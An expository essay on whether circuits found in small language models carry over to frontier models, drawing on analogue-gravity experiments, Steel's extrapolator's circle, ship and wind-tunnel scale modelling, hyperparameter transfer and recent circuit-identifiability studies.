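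This inference depends on direct evidence that the model fits the target in the accessible range, and on quantum mechanics, a well-tested general theory that covers both systems. Evans and colleagues claim only moderate support for the conclusions, weaker than a direct experiment would give but stronger than anything available for black holes.

Nappo and Cangiotti try to draw a modest conclusion about black holes without such access and without a universality theorem. They think such a theorem supports Hawking's prediction only if its conditions hold in black holes, and that nobody has independent evidence that they do. They rely instead on similarities that physicists can recognise without accepting Hawking's model. Black holes and their analogues both have a stable horizon that traps waves and a maximum wave speed, and in both the simple wave equation may fail at very short distances. Unruh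 illustrated the similarity in a 1972 seminar with a fish screaming inside a waterfall.

Nappo and Cangiotti then address the doubt about very short waves, which makes Hawking's prediction less certain than his model. If the radiation appears in a fluid even though the fluid's equations fail at the scale of atoms, it becomes somewhat more likely that a similar failure is harmless in black holes too. The experiment narrows the gap between confidence in the model and confidence in the prediction, but it doesn't support the model itself. They accept that significant confirmation would have to come by other means, such as direct observation.

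This avoids circularity by claiming less, but it depends on having no *known* difference that undermines the comparison. Nobody knows what happens to very short waves near a black hole, so we could easily be unaware of a critical difference there. Nappo and Cangiotti partly address this with evidence that the effect survives when fluids depart strongly or moderately from the simple wave equation. The results are more ambiguous when the departure is very small.

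### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel made a similar complaint about animal research in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, the simplest approach is to assume that a result in animals also holds in people unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Under this approach, the less researchers know about either species, the easier it is to justify the extrapolation, because they know of fewer differences.

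Researchers therefore need positive evidence that the relevant mechanisms are alike in animals and people. But they use animals because they cannot study those mechanisms fully in people. Once they know enough about people to tell whether an animal is suitable, they may no longer need the animal. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution, comparative process tracing, is to work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare only some of its stages with the target. Researchers choose the stages where the species are likely to differ and where a difference would change the conclusion. They can sometimes save effort by comparing a late stage. If any important earlier difference would have to show up there, a match is evidence that the earlier stages are alike too.

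Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it have a higher risk of cancer, but that correlation could have another cause, and exposing people to it in a trial would be unethical. Researchers therefore had to decide whether people were more like rats or mice. They focused on metabolism, because the way a body processes a compound often determines whether it causes cancer.

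The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice were extremely effective at making the toxin harmless, while rats and people were not. In rat liver cells, a product of the toxin attached to DNA, and those cells had unusually high rates of one mutation. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better model of people than the mouse, although they had not followed the whole process in a living person. Trott notes that some comparisons set human cells in a dish against cells in live rats, so the dish could account for part of any difference.

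Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, describes a theorem behind the method. Suppose a toxin causes cancer in rats and none of its pathways to cancer works against another. Then the toxin also causes cancer in humans if the mechanism is intact in at least some humans. This conclusion is quite weak. For a language model, the equivalent would be that a head contributes to the output on some inputs, not that it accounts for most of a behaviour.

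Russo also objects that the theorem establishes a cause and not a mechanism. Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects, so inferring the mechanism requires a further step that the theorem doesn't provide. This matters more in interpretability than in toxicology. A health agency may only need to know that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but the claim about a previous-token head concerns how the model produces its answer.

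Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, also finds the circle in economics. Some statistical methods for carrying results from one population to another need so much information about the target that researchers could calculate the effect from that information alone. Khosrowi also doubts that process tracing will help with most policy questions. It suits attributive extrapolation, which means inferring whether something is a cause in the target, as with aflatoxin in people. Policymakers more often need predictive extrapolation, which means inferring what an intervention would do there. Khosrowi thinks process tracing is of little use for such predictions when it relies on the statistical evidence economists prefer, and suggests that economists may also need qualitative evidence.

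A 1994 auction of American broadcasting licences shows the difficulty of prediction. Economists first tested possible designs in the laboratory, but they could not compare their experiments with the later stages of the real auction, which had not happened yet. Russo recounts that the chosen design worked as expected. This was evidence for the extrapolation, but it came only after the decision to rely on it.

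### How far the problem reaches neural networks

Trott thinks many problems in research on language models are about the limits of extrapolation. One example is the use of language models as stand-ins for human minds, where researchers disagree about which conclusions are reliable. Trott recommends working through particular cases with the extrapolator's circle in mind. Steel's method can also be applied when one network stands in for another.

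Researchers might trace how a small model completes repeated text, using a previous-token head and then an induction head, and infer that a frontier model does the same. A frontier model has many more heads, so its induction head could get its information by another route. The connection between the two heads is therefore a good stage to compare between the models.

Researchers with access to the weights can switch off the early head and see whether the later one still attends to the right token. If it no longer does, the frontier model has the connection that was most in doubt. If it still does, the small model may be a poor guide to that connection. Either way, they learn something about the frontier model without first explaining how it completes repeated text.

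A check like this is not circular, because researchers can run it before they know the answer and the expected result is more likely if the two models share the mechanism than if they do not. In the previous section's invented example, experiments on small models could never raise the probability of the claim above 0.8, and one successful experiment raised it to 0.65. Suppose a check on the frontier model gives the expected result with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. One success would then raise the probability from 0.65 to about 0.85, which is above the 0.8 limit for experiments on small models alone.

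Other checks reveal less, or reveal so much that the small model is no longer needed as evidence.

| Check on the frontier model | What the expected result shows | What still depends on the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers on repeated text | The two models behave alike | The whole account of the mechanism |
| Record where the heads attend | A suitable early head exists | Evidence that such a head does this job |
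| Switch off the early head and observe the later one | The connection most in doubt is present | Evidence for the stages not tested |
| Switch off both heads on varied texts, measure the output and look for backups | The two heads do this job in this model | Only the idea of where to look |

Comparing answers and recording attention do little to remove the circularity, because neither shows what an attention head contributes. Testing the full claim on the frontier model makes the surrogate unnecessary as evidence, although the surrogate may have saved researchers a long search. The surrogate is most useful as evidence when the full test is hard to run but the doubtful stage is easy to check.

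Automated tools could also make the full test easy to run. In the earlier paper on previous-token heads, Trott considers a future in which such tools find the circuits in every new model, and argues that a theory of which findings generalise would still be valuable because it would explain what makes two models alike and help researchers organise the results. That is a good reason to keep comparing models, but it doesn't give a small model a special role as evidence about a large one that the tools can examine directly.

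The circularity objection is therefore much weaker for a developer than for a physicist studying black holes. In Field's terms, the model's behaviour is open to testing, although a developer can know all the weights without knowing how the computation they produce is organised. Outsiders who receive only text are closer to the physicist's position. They can compare answers, but they need the developer, or someone with similar access, to test the connection between the heads.

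If a company uses today's small models to predict the mechanisms of its next frontier model, nobody can compare even one stage in the new model until training has begun, because its weights don't exist yet. Until then, the company can base its prediction partly on how well similar predictions have worked before. Changing an existing model can also make an earlier check out of date. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Landowners then needed faster harvests and rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers, which changed the economic relationships that an earlier study would have described. Similarly, retraining a model to weaken one mechanism could lead it to rely on another, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison afterwards.

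Even with full access to a model, researchers can run it on only a small fraction of its possible inputs. The Bose-Hubbard targets are similar, since they are easy to measure in some conditions and hard in others. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to justify extending a tested model to new conditions, but researchers have no equally well-tested theory of what training produces in a neural network. If switching off the early head disrupts the later one on short strings of repeated letters, the two heads may still work differently when a phrase recurs in a long document, so researchers would have to test that separately.

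## Is there a law of scale models for neural networks?

Engineers have used small models to design ships and aircraft for well over a century. They use a general theory of similarity to work out which quantities must match for the model's results to apply to the real thing. With such a theory for neural networks, researchers could calculate which findings from a small network should hold for a frontier model. So far they have rules for keeping training predictable as networks grow, but no rule for predicting which circuits will form.

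### When a model is similar enough

A student who is 1.5 metres tall and casts a 2-metre shadow can work out that a tree with a 16-metre shadow is 12 metres tall. Sunlight reaches the student and the tree at the same angle, so the ratio of height to shadow is the same for both. The philosopher Sterrett, in *Scale Modeling*, uses this method to introduce the more general idea of physical similarity. Two systems are physically similar with respect to some behaviour if the dimensionless groups that determine that behaviour have the same values in both. A dimensionless group is a ratio of quantities whose units cancel, such as the Mach number, which is an object's speed divided by the speed of sound.

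The behaviour depends only on these groups, so matching them makes the two systems behave alike and lets engineers convert a measurement on the model into a prediction for the full-size system. Shrinking every length by the same factor is rarely enough. To model an ocean cable, for example, engineers used plastic piping that stretched by the right amount and added powdered lead to give it the right density. Sterrett points out that similarity is objective but always relative to a behaviour, so a model that correctly predicts how heat spreads through a building may be useless for predicting how the building responds to an earthquake.

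The standard way to find the groups is a theorem that the physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem* notes earlier versions by Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911. Suppose that a behaviour depends on *n* quantities, and that expressing them takes *k* basic dimensions, such as mass, length and time. Some equation relates the quantities:

f(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = 0

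A law of nature cannot depend on whether we measure in feet or metres, so both sides of any such equation must have the same dimensions. It follows that the equation is equivalent to one relating only *n* − *k* independent dimensionless groups:

F(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ₋ₖ) = 0

Engineers can use this result without knowing either equation. They need only a complete list of the relevant quantities, as Sterrett explains in *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis* (2009).

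A simple example is a pendulum making small swings, whose period *T* might depend on its length *L*, its mass *m* and the strength of gravity *g*. These four quantities involve three basic dimensions, so they form one dimensionless group, *gT*²/*L*. The mass drops out because no other quantity on the list contains a mass to cancel it. Because there is only one group, its value must be the same for every such pendulum, so the length is proportional to the square of the period. Galileo used this relation to find the length of a string whose upper end was out of sight, as Sterrett recounts in *Physically Similar Systems*. If the long string swings 20 times while a string one *braccio* long swings 240 times, its period is 12 times as long, so its length is 144 *braccia*.

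Buckingham's own example was a ship's propeller, whose behaviour depends on seven quantities, including its diameter, its rate of rotation and the viscosity of the water. Three basic dimensions are enough to express them, so a model has to match four groups. But the theorem does not help engineers check the list. If they leave out a quantity that matters, their model can match every group they know of and still give wrong results.

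### Why a small ship cannot match a large one

Two dimensionless groups determine most of the drag on a ship's hull. The Froude number, *V*/√(*gL*), governs the waves the ship makes, where *V* is its speed and *L* its length. The Reynolds number, *VL*/*ν*, governs friction and turbulence, where *ν* is the viscosity of the water.

A model 1/25 as long as the ship must move at 1/5 of the ship's speed to match its Froude number, because the required speed shrinks with the square root of length. In the same water, the model's Reynolds number is then 1/5 × 1/25, or 1/125 of the ship's. To match the Reynolds number instead, the model would have to move at 25 times the ship's speed, and its Froude number would be 125 times too large. If the ship is 150 metres long and travels at 10 metres a second, the 6-metre model would have to move at 2 metres a second to match the Froude number and at 250 metres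 a second, about the speed of an airliner, to match the Reynolds number.

The model could match both numbers in a fluid with 1/125 of water's viscosity, but no common fluid is that thin. In *Modeling and Similarity*, Wassgren (2016) runs into the same problem with a model at 1/100 of full size. Sterrett explains that this usually happens because there are generally more groups to match than quantities the experimenter can adjust, so only a full-size model can match them all.

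The usual remedy goes back to the nineteenth-century engineer William Froude. Engineers match the Froude number and deal with friction by calculation.

1. They tow the model at the matching speed and measure its total drag.
2. They calculate the friction on the model and subtract it. Most of what remains is due to waves.
3. They scale the remainder up to the ship, which is possible because the Froude numbers match.
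4. They calculate the friction on the ship and add it.

The correction is large. Engineers express drag as a coefficient, the force divided by half the product of the water's density, the hull's wetted area and the square of its speed. A standard formula gives friction coefficients of about 0.0029 for the model and 0.0015 for the 150-metre ship. Suppose the model's total coefficient is 0.0040. The part due to waves is then 0.0011, and adding the ship's friction coefficient gives a total of 0.0026 for the ship. Applying the model's total directly to the ship would overestimate its drag by more than half.

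Wassgren reports that this procedure predicted an American frigate's drag to within about 5%, using a 1/80-scale model. It is still approximate because it treats friction and waves as separate effects. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022) explain in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics* that the layer of slow water along the hull changes the waves, and that the layer's thickness depends on the Reynolds number. One analysis they cite put viscosity's contribution to wave drag at up to 10%.

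Engineers also build models that are deliberately out of proportion. Sterrett, in *Experimentation on Analogue Models*, describes a model of Lake Superior at 1/300,000 of the lake's horizontal size but 1/1,000 of its depth. Without this distortion, the water would have been barely a millimetre deep. The speed of waves in shallow water is proportional to the square root of the depth, so waves in the model travelled about 32 times slower than in the lake, but over distances 300,000 times shorter. A day on the lake therefore took about nine seconds in the model. The distortion didn't invalidate the researchers' conclusions because they knew how to correct for it.

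### A failure that appeared only at high speed

A model can fail badly when engineers cannot calculate the effect of a mismatch. *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (Cahill and Connor, 1979) describes such a failure with the C-141, an American military transport aircraft. At high speed, air accelerating over a wing can exceed the speed of sound and then slow abruptly at a shock wave. In some flights, the C-141's shock was farther back than wind-tunnel tests had indicated, by 20% of the distance from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. This changed the forces on the wing under conditions critical to its structural design.

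Tests in 1975 covered the gap between the Reynolds numbers of the earlier tunnels and those of flight. After the engineers allowed for small differences in the wing's angle, the Reynolds number explained the entire discrepancy. They also found that the effect changed too irregularly for anyone to have predicted the flight result by extending the curve from the earlier tests.

A small model could have looked reliable if it had been tested only at lower speeds. Loving's *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* compares tunnel and flight measurements for a large cargo aircraft. At Mach 0.75, where the air stayed below the speed of sound all over the wing, the pressures agreed well. At Mach 0.85, part of the flow was supersonic, and the shock was again about 20% out of place. The Reynolds numbers in the tunnel and in flight differed at both speeds, but the difference mattered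 much more after the flow had entered a new regime.

Loving suspected the layer of slow air next to the wing, which is thicker relative to the wing on a small model. When this layer separates from the surface, it pushes the shock forward. Experimenters had been using a rough strip near the front of the model to make the layer turbulent. Moving the strip back made the layer thinner. With no strip, the layer's calculated thickness at the rear edge was the same relative to the wing as in flight, and the shock moved to almost the right place. The model's Reynolds number was still wrong, but the layer's relative thickness seemed to be what mattered.

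### Training settings that carry over

The pi theorem gives little help with neural networks. Their width, depth, number of parameters and number of training tokens are all counts, which have no units. The number of basic dimensions, *k*, is therefore zero, so *n* quantities still leave *n* dimensionless groups and the theorem simplifies nothing. Sterrett describes it as an open question whether similarity in this sense applies to sciences other than physics.

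Engineers can also derive the groups from the equations that govern a system. Researchers know the equations for training a network and have used them to derive a scaling rule called maximal update parametrization. The rule concerns hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights.

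A very simple network shows the problem that the rule solves. It is linear, with one input *x*, *n* hidden neurons and one output. The output is the sum of *vᵢuᵢx* over the neurons, where *uᵢ* is a neuron's input weight and *vᵢ* its output weight. In the standard set-up, the input weights start with a typical size of 1. A basic training step adds *θuᵢ* to each *vᵢ*, where *θ* depends on the error and the learning rate. This changes the output by about *θx* times the sum of the *uᵢ*², which is close to *n*. The same learning rate therefore changes the output of a network with 8,192 neurons 32 times as much as that of a network with 256.

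Dividing the learning rate for the output weights by *n* removes this dependence on width. The full rule adjusts every layer so that an update has roughly the same effect on the network's activity at any width. For Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight, the rule for a network *m* times as wide is as follows.

| Weights | Variance of starting values | Learning rate |
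|---|---|---|
| Input | Same | Same |
| Hidden | ÷ *m* | ÷ *m* |
| Output | ÷ *m*² | ÷ *m* |

The standard set-up keeps all the learning rates the same and divides the output variance only by *m*. In a transformer, the new rule also slightly changes how attention heads compute their scores.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested whether settings chosen for a small network would also suit a large one. In the standard set-up, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With the new rule, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training run.

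The theory covers changes in width. Yang and colleagues found that settings also carried over when they changed depth, batch size, text length and training time, but their evidence for this was experimental and came only from transformers. Settings that limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not carry over. Yang and colleagues also caution that a new task or dataset may need its own tuning.

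The rule works much like matching a Froude number. A developer who keeps the relative effect of each update constant can infer the large network's best settings from the small one. However, this only predicts how to train the large network well, and two networks that share a good learning rate may still learn different mechanisms.

### Do networks of different widths learn the same things?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) studied more than training settings. They trained image classifiers and transformers of different widths under the same rule and compared the networks' losses, predictions on individual examples and internal activity. They called a property consistent if its value stabilized beyond some width.

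Many properties were similar across networks of different widths. Sufficiently wide networks had almost the same loss throughout training on an easy image task, and they gave nearly the same scores to the same test examples. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, attention patterns became more alike as width increased. The distribution of activity across the neurons in a layer was also consistent. This similarity depended on the scaling rule and was absent in at least one other common set-up.

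The necessary width depended on the task: about 128 channels per layer for the easy image task, about 512 for a harder one, and a width of about 4,000 for a single pass through the Wikipedia text. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then gradually fell behind. Ship and pipe engineers often find a similar threshold. Wassgren notes that friction in a rough pipe stops depending on the Reynolds number once that number is large enough, so a scale model above the threshold does not need to match the Reynolds number exactly. But for neural networks, the threshold rises with the difficulty of the task and the length of training. Researchers most want to use small networks to study frontier models, but these train on very difficult tasks for a very long time, so a small network is least likely to be wide enough for them.

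Training many copies of the small network would not solve this. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of narrow networks started from different random weights. This removed the variation between copies, but the average still performed worse than a single wide network. They also found that when networks trained on the same images many times, their losses on those images did not converge even at large widths.

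Vyas and colleagues suggest that induction heads might also form in a consistent way across widths. Their attention results make this plausible but do not establish it, because they do not show what the heads contribute to the output. The researchers also kept the number of heads fixed as they widened their transformers, whereas larger models usually have more heads.

### When loss curves collapse onto one

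A network's loss measures its prediction error, and it falls during training. Larger models train for longer and reach lower losses, so their loss curves look different. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that they could rescale these curves to make them nearly identical. For each model, they measured progress as a fraction *x* of its training run. They then subtracted the loss that no model could avoid, *L*₀, and divided by the final value of what was left:

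ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the contents of small images. For each task, the rescaled curves fell on top of one another as long as each model's training length made the best use of its computing budget. When the learning rate also fell to zero during training, the curves for different model sizes differed less than those for separate runs of one model, in some cases for the last half of training.

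For a constant learning rate, a short derivation explains the result. Researchers often find that the loss of a model with *p* parameters after *t* training tokens has roughly this form, with suitable units for *t* and *p*:

L = L₀ + t^−μ + p^−ν

The first power is the loss due to limited training, and the second is the loss due to limited size. The computing cost is proportional to *t* × *p*. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when *μt*^−μ = *νp*^−ν, which means that the two parts of the loss have a constant ratio, *r* = *ν*/*μ*, at the end of training. Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

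ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of parameters has cancelled out. If *r* is 1 and *μ* is 0.5, for example, a model of any size has 21% more avoidable loss halfway through training than at the end.

The ratio *r* resembles a dimensionless group in a scale model, because keeping it constant makes models of different sizes follow the same curve. But no general principle gives its value, so Qiu and colleagues had to estimate *L*₀ and the best training length from experiments, separately for each task.

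The collapse is also a sensitive test of whether developers have scaled a network properly. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, the curves no longer matched, even among small networks whose final losses were almost the same as those of properly scaled ones. Training the larger chess models for too long also separated the curves. A developer could use such a mismatch as an early warning that a small model is a poor guide to a large one's training.

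### What a similarity law for circuits would need

None of these rules predicts which circuit forms. Loss is an average over many predictions, and two networks can reach the same average in different ways. Sterrett discusses a similar case in fluids, observed by the nineteenth-century physicist Helmholtz. The same equations describe a smoothly flowing liquid without friction and a steady electric current, yet the two can behave differently in the same channel because a liquid can tear apart along a surface.

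To apply scale-model reasoning to circuits, researchers would first need a list of the quantities that determine which circuit training produces. The circuit for repeated text, with its previous-token head and induction head, suggests several candidates.

| Quantity | How it might affect the circuit |
|---|---|
| Width and number of heads | Extra heads may provide other ways to identify the preceding token |
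| Depth | The two heads must be in different layers, so a one-layer network cannot use this circuit |
| Training data, in total and per parameter | A network may stop training before the circuit has formed |
| Task mixture | If repeated text is rare, the circuit does little to reduce the loss |
| Sparsity | With few nonzero weights, a network may have to rely on one route where a dense network uses several |

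The list is probably incomplete. For example, whether a network stores features in superposition may depend on how many features it needs and how often they occur.

It is also unclear how to combine these quantities into groups. An obvious candidate is training tokens per parameter, which is close to what Qiu and colleagues kept constant in their chess models. It seems to be the wrong group for previous-token heads, because Trott found that these appeared after about two billion tokens in Pythia models of every size tested. That is about 140 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and 5 in the largest. If tokens per parameter controlled the timing, the largest model would have needed 29 times as many tokens as the smallest. The total number of tokens fits this result better, although the number of training steps would fit just as well.

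This creates the same kind of conflict as the ship model. Suppose a previous-token head always takes two billion tokens to form, and a target with 10 billion parameters trains on 200 billion tokens. The head forms after 1% of the target's training. A surrogate with 100 million parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter would train on two billion tokens, so the head would form only as training ended. If the surrogate trained on all 200 billion tokens, the head would form after 1% of training, as in the target, but the surrogate would have 100 times as many tokens per parameter and its loss curve would no longer match the target's. Only a full-size network could match both the head's timing and the number of tokens per parameter.

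Froude's remedy is not available here, because researchers have no formula for how the mismatch affects a circuit. They can still follow the more general practice of building several models that each match the target in a different respect. A surrogate that matches the loss curve would suit questions about training, and one trained on far more text would be better for questions about the head. A toy network trained only on repeated strings is like the model of Lake Superior, since it exaggerates one feature to make it easier to study, but the lake's researchers could calculate how the exaggerated depth changed their results.

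A law for circuits might instead come from measurements. After the problems with the C-141, Cahill and Connor searched by trial, rather than from theory, for a combination of quantities that would bring the wind tunnel and flight data together. They found one that placed the data for each part of the wing on a single curve. A higher Reynolds number moved the curve without changing its shape. The combination worked for the C-141 and for the C-5, a larger transport with a similar wing. It failed for a third wing with a different design until they added the position of the shock.

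Researchers could look for a similar pattern by measuring when and where a circuit forms in many open networks. The third wing shows why those networks should differ in design as well as size. Cahill and Connor could also check their curve against flight data from full-size aircraft. Only the companies that own frontier models could supply the equivalent data on circuits in those models.

### Crossing into a new regime

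Even a well-tested pattern can fail if larger networks solve a task in a new way. Small models might complete repeated text with the two-head circuit while models above a certain size rely mainly on a different one, much as airflow changes between Mach 0.75 and Mach 0.85. Every test below that size would support the surrogate, so testing more small models would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

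A network's internal mechanism can change abruptly while its loss curve stays smooth. If a new circuit forms suddenly and lowers the loss by 1 on the 1% of tokens where it is useful, the average loss falls by only 0.01, which is easy to miss in a curve covering all of training. If the new circuit replaces an old one that worked equally well, the loss need not change. To detect such a change, researchers have to measure the circuit itself, for example by repeating the same ablation at each model size.

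Measurements at several sizes would help most if they extended close to the target size, as the 1975 tests did for the C-141. The available results vary greatly in how far they extend. Yang and colleagues checked their training settings on a model about 170 times as large as the one they had tuned. Qiu and colleagues' loss curves cover only an eightfold range of sizes, and Trott's measurements of previous-token heads cover about a 29-fold range. Loving's partial fix suggests that researchers could instead reproduce the condition that causes the change in a small model, for example by giving it many spare heads. But they would first need some idea of what causes the change, and Loving got that idea by comparing a scale model with an aircraft that had already flown.

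## When do two networks have the same mechanism?

To claim that a mechanism carries over from a small network to a frontier model, researchers need a way to tell whether two networks share a mechanism. The comparison has to be more abstract than matching weights directly. Swapping two attention heads within a layer, together with all their weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged. The numbering of heads is therefore arbitrary, and there is no particular reason for heads with the same number to do the same job in two separately trained networks. Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism can depend on how abstract the comparison is.

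### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists group brain cells by what they do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though the cells vary between animals. Drawing on this approach, Trott proposes five axes along which components of two networks might correspond.

| Axis | Example of a match |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both networks have a head that supplies the identity of the preceding token |
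| Developmental | The head forms after about two billion tokens of training in both |
| Positional | The head is in layer 3 of both, or halfway up both |
| Relational | In both, the head passes information to an induction head in a later layer |
| Configurational | The head's weights lie in the same region of weight space in both |

Trott treats a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Matches on the other axes can strengthen the case but do not replace a functional match, since two heads could form at the same time and perform different functions.

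His study of previous-token heads in Pythia tested the developmental and positional axes. He measured attention at 16 points in each training run, on sentences from ten English stories. The curves of each model's highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise, near step 1,000 at every size, is better evidence than these correlations.

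Position was far less consistent. Even in the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention, so his results don't show whether the heads correspond on the functional axis, the only one he considers necessary.

### Same outputs, different insides

A functional match is itself harder to establish than it sounds, because two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Take the function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. An "exclusion" circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are:

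P = A or B; Q = A and B; output = P and not Q

A "two-case" circuit checks for each acceptable case separately:

R = A and not B; S = B and not A; output = R or S

| A | B | P | Q | Exclusion output | R | S | Two-case output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits' outputs agree in every row, so testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, but ablation can. If an experimenter forces Q to 0, the exclusion circuit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Forcing R or S to 0 in the two-case circuit doesn't cause that error, because both are already 0 for those inputs. Someone who found the exclusion circuit in a surrogate would therefore make wrong predictions about ablations in a target that used the two-case circuit.

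The neurons in a trained network aren't labelled P, Q, R and S, and even interventions may not settle which algorithm the network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's gates would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 arrangements.

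Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the field's own tests do not single out one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. This gives some hope that networks trained on many tasks have fewer rival readings, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

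How much the choice between two readings of a network matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer can use either reading if both predict the same behaviour and the same effects of every planned intervention. The choice matters more for transfer, because two readings that agree about the surrogate may make different predictions about the target.

### Many circuits in one language model

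Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the answer is Mary. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both ranked the right name above the other one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those found in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

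The results don't quite support the conclusion that GPT-2 contains two separate mechanisms for the task. Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, which is near chance, even though nearly all of the other circuit was still in place. So the circuits are not independent copies, either of which could take over if the other were removed.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search to obtain 20 circuits. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 alone still favoured the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits share much of the mechanism despite having few connections in common. Three of the 11, forming a path from the input through the first MLP to a single late attention head and on to the output, reached 86.7% by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely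 affected it, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

Circuits can also differ in structure without any detectable difference in what they compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for completing repeated sequences from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three extractions for each model and token condition produced 75 circuits. These differed between bands, and the ones for rare tokens were larger, as if the models had separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

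Further tests gave no sign of separate mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Repeating the extraction within a single band also produced different circuits, which means that much of the variation came from the extraction procedure. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The method distinguished the two rules, but it could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation among features within one component.

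The result depended on testing exactly the connections that the procedure had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which restores much of the original model. In this study, that practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the pattern.

These results are a reason to test whether a circuit found in one condition works in another, instead of measuring how much two circuits overlap. Overlap only partly predicts transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and a circuit for one variant often fails on the other. Median overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest for pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction (0.45), but it was almost the same for pairs whose circuits transferred in only one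 direction (0.55) as for those that transferred in both (0.54). In one set of variants, which differed in the position of the relevant item, overlap and transfer both declined as the positions got further apart.

Researchers can run this test directly within one model. To run it between a small model and a large one, they first have to decide which components correspond, because a list of connections in the small model does not identify anything in the large one.

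### How the comparison rule can decide the answer

How two networks are compared can determine the result, even when they have the same layout. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads each to write steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given proofs of *p* and *q*, for example, a network had to write the step that proves "*p* and *q*". They generated the problems from fixed rules, so they knew the structure of each task. Their main comparison was between a dense network and one with 75% of its weights held at zero.

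They ranked the contents of the extracted circuits and compared the top ten entries from each network, dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. A score of 1 means the lists have the same entries, and 0 means they share none. In one version, the entries were connections grouped by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by whether those components also served simpler proofs. In another, they were attention heads.

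| What they compared | Proofs both networks solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, weighted by their scores | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Heads, with ties settled by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, with ties settled at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The networks were about as similar as expected by chance when compared by groups of connections. They seemed to share most of a circuit when compared by attention heads, but no longer did after Sheng and Fu changed how they broke ties.

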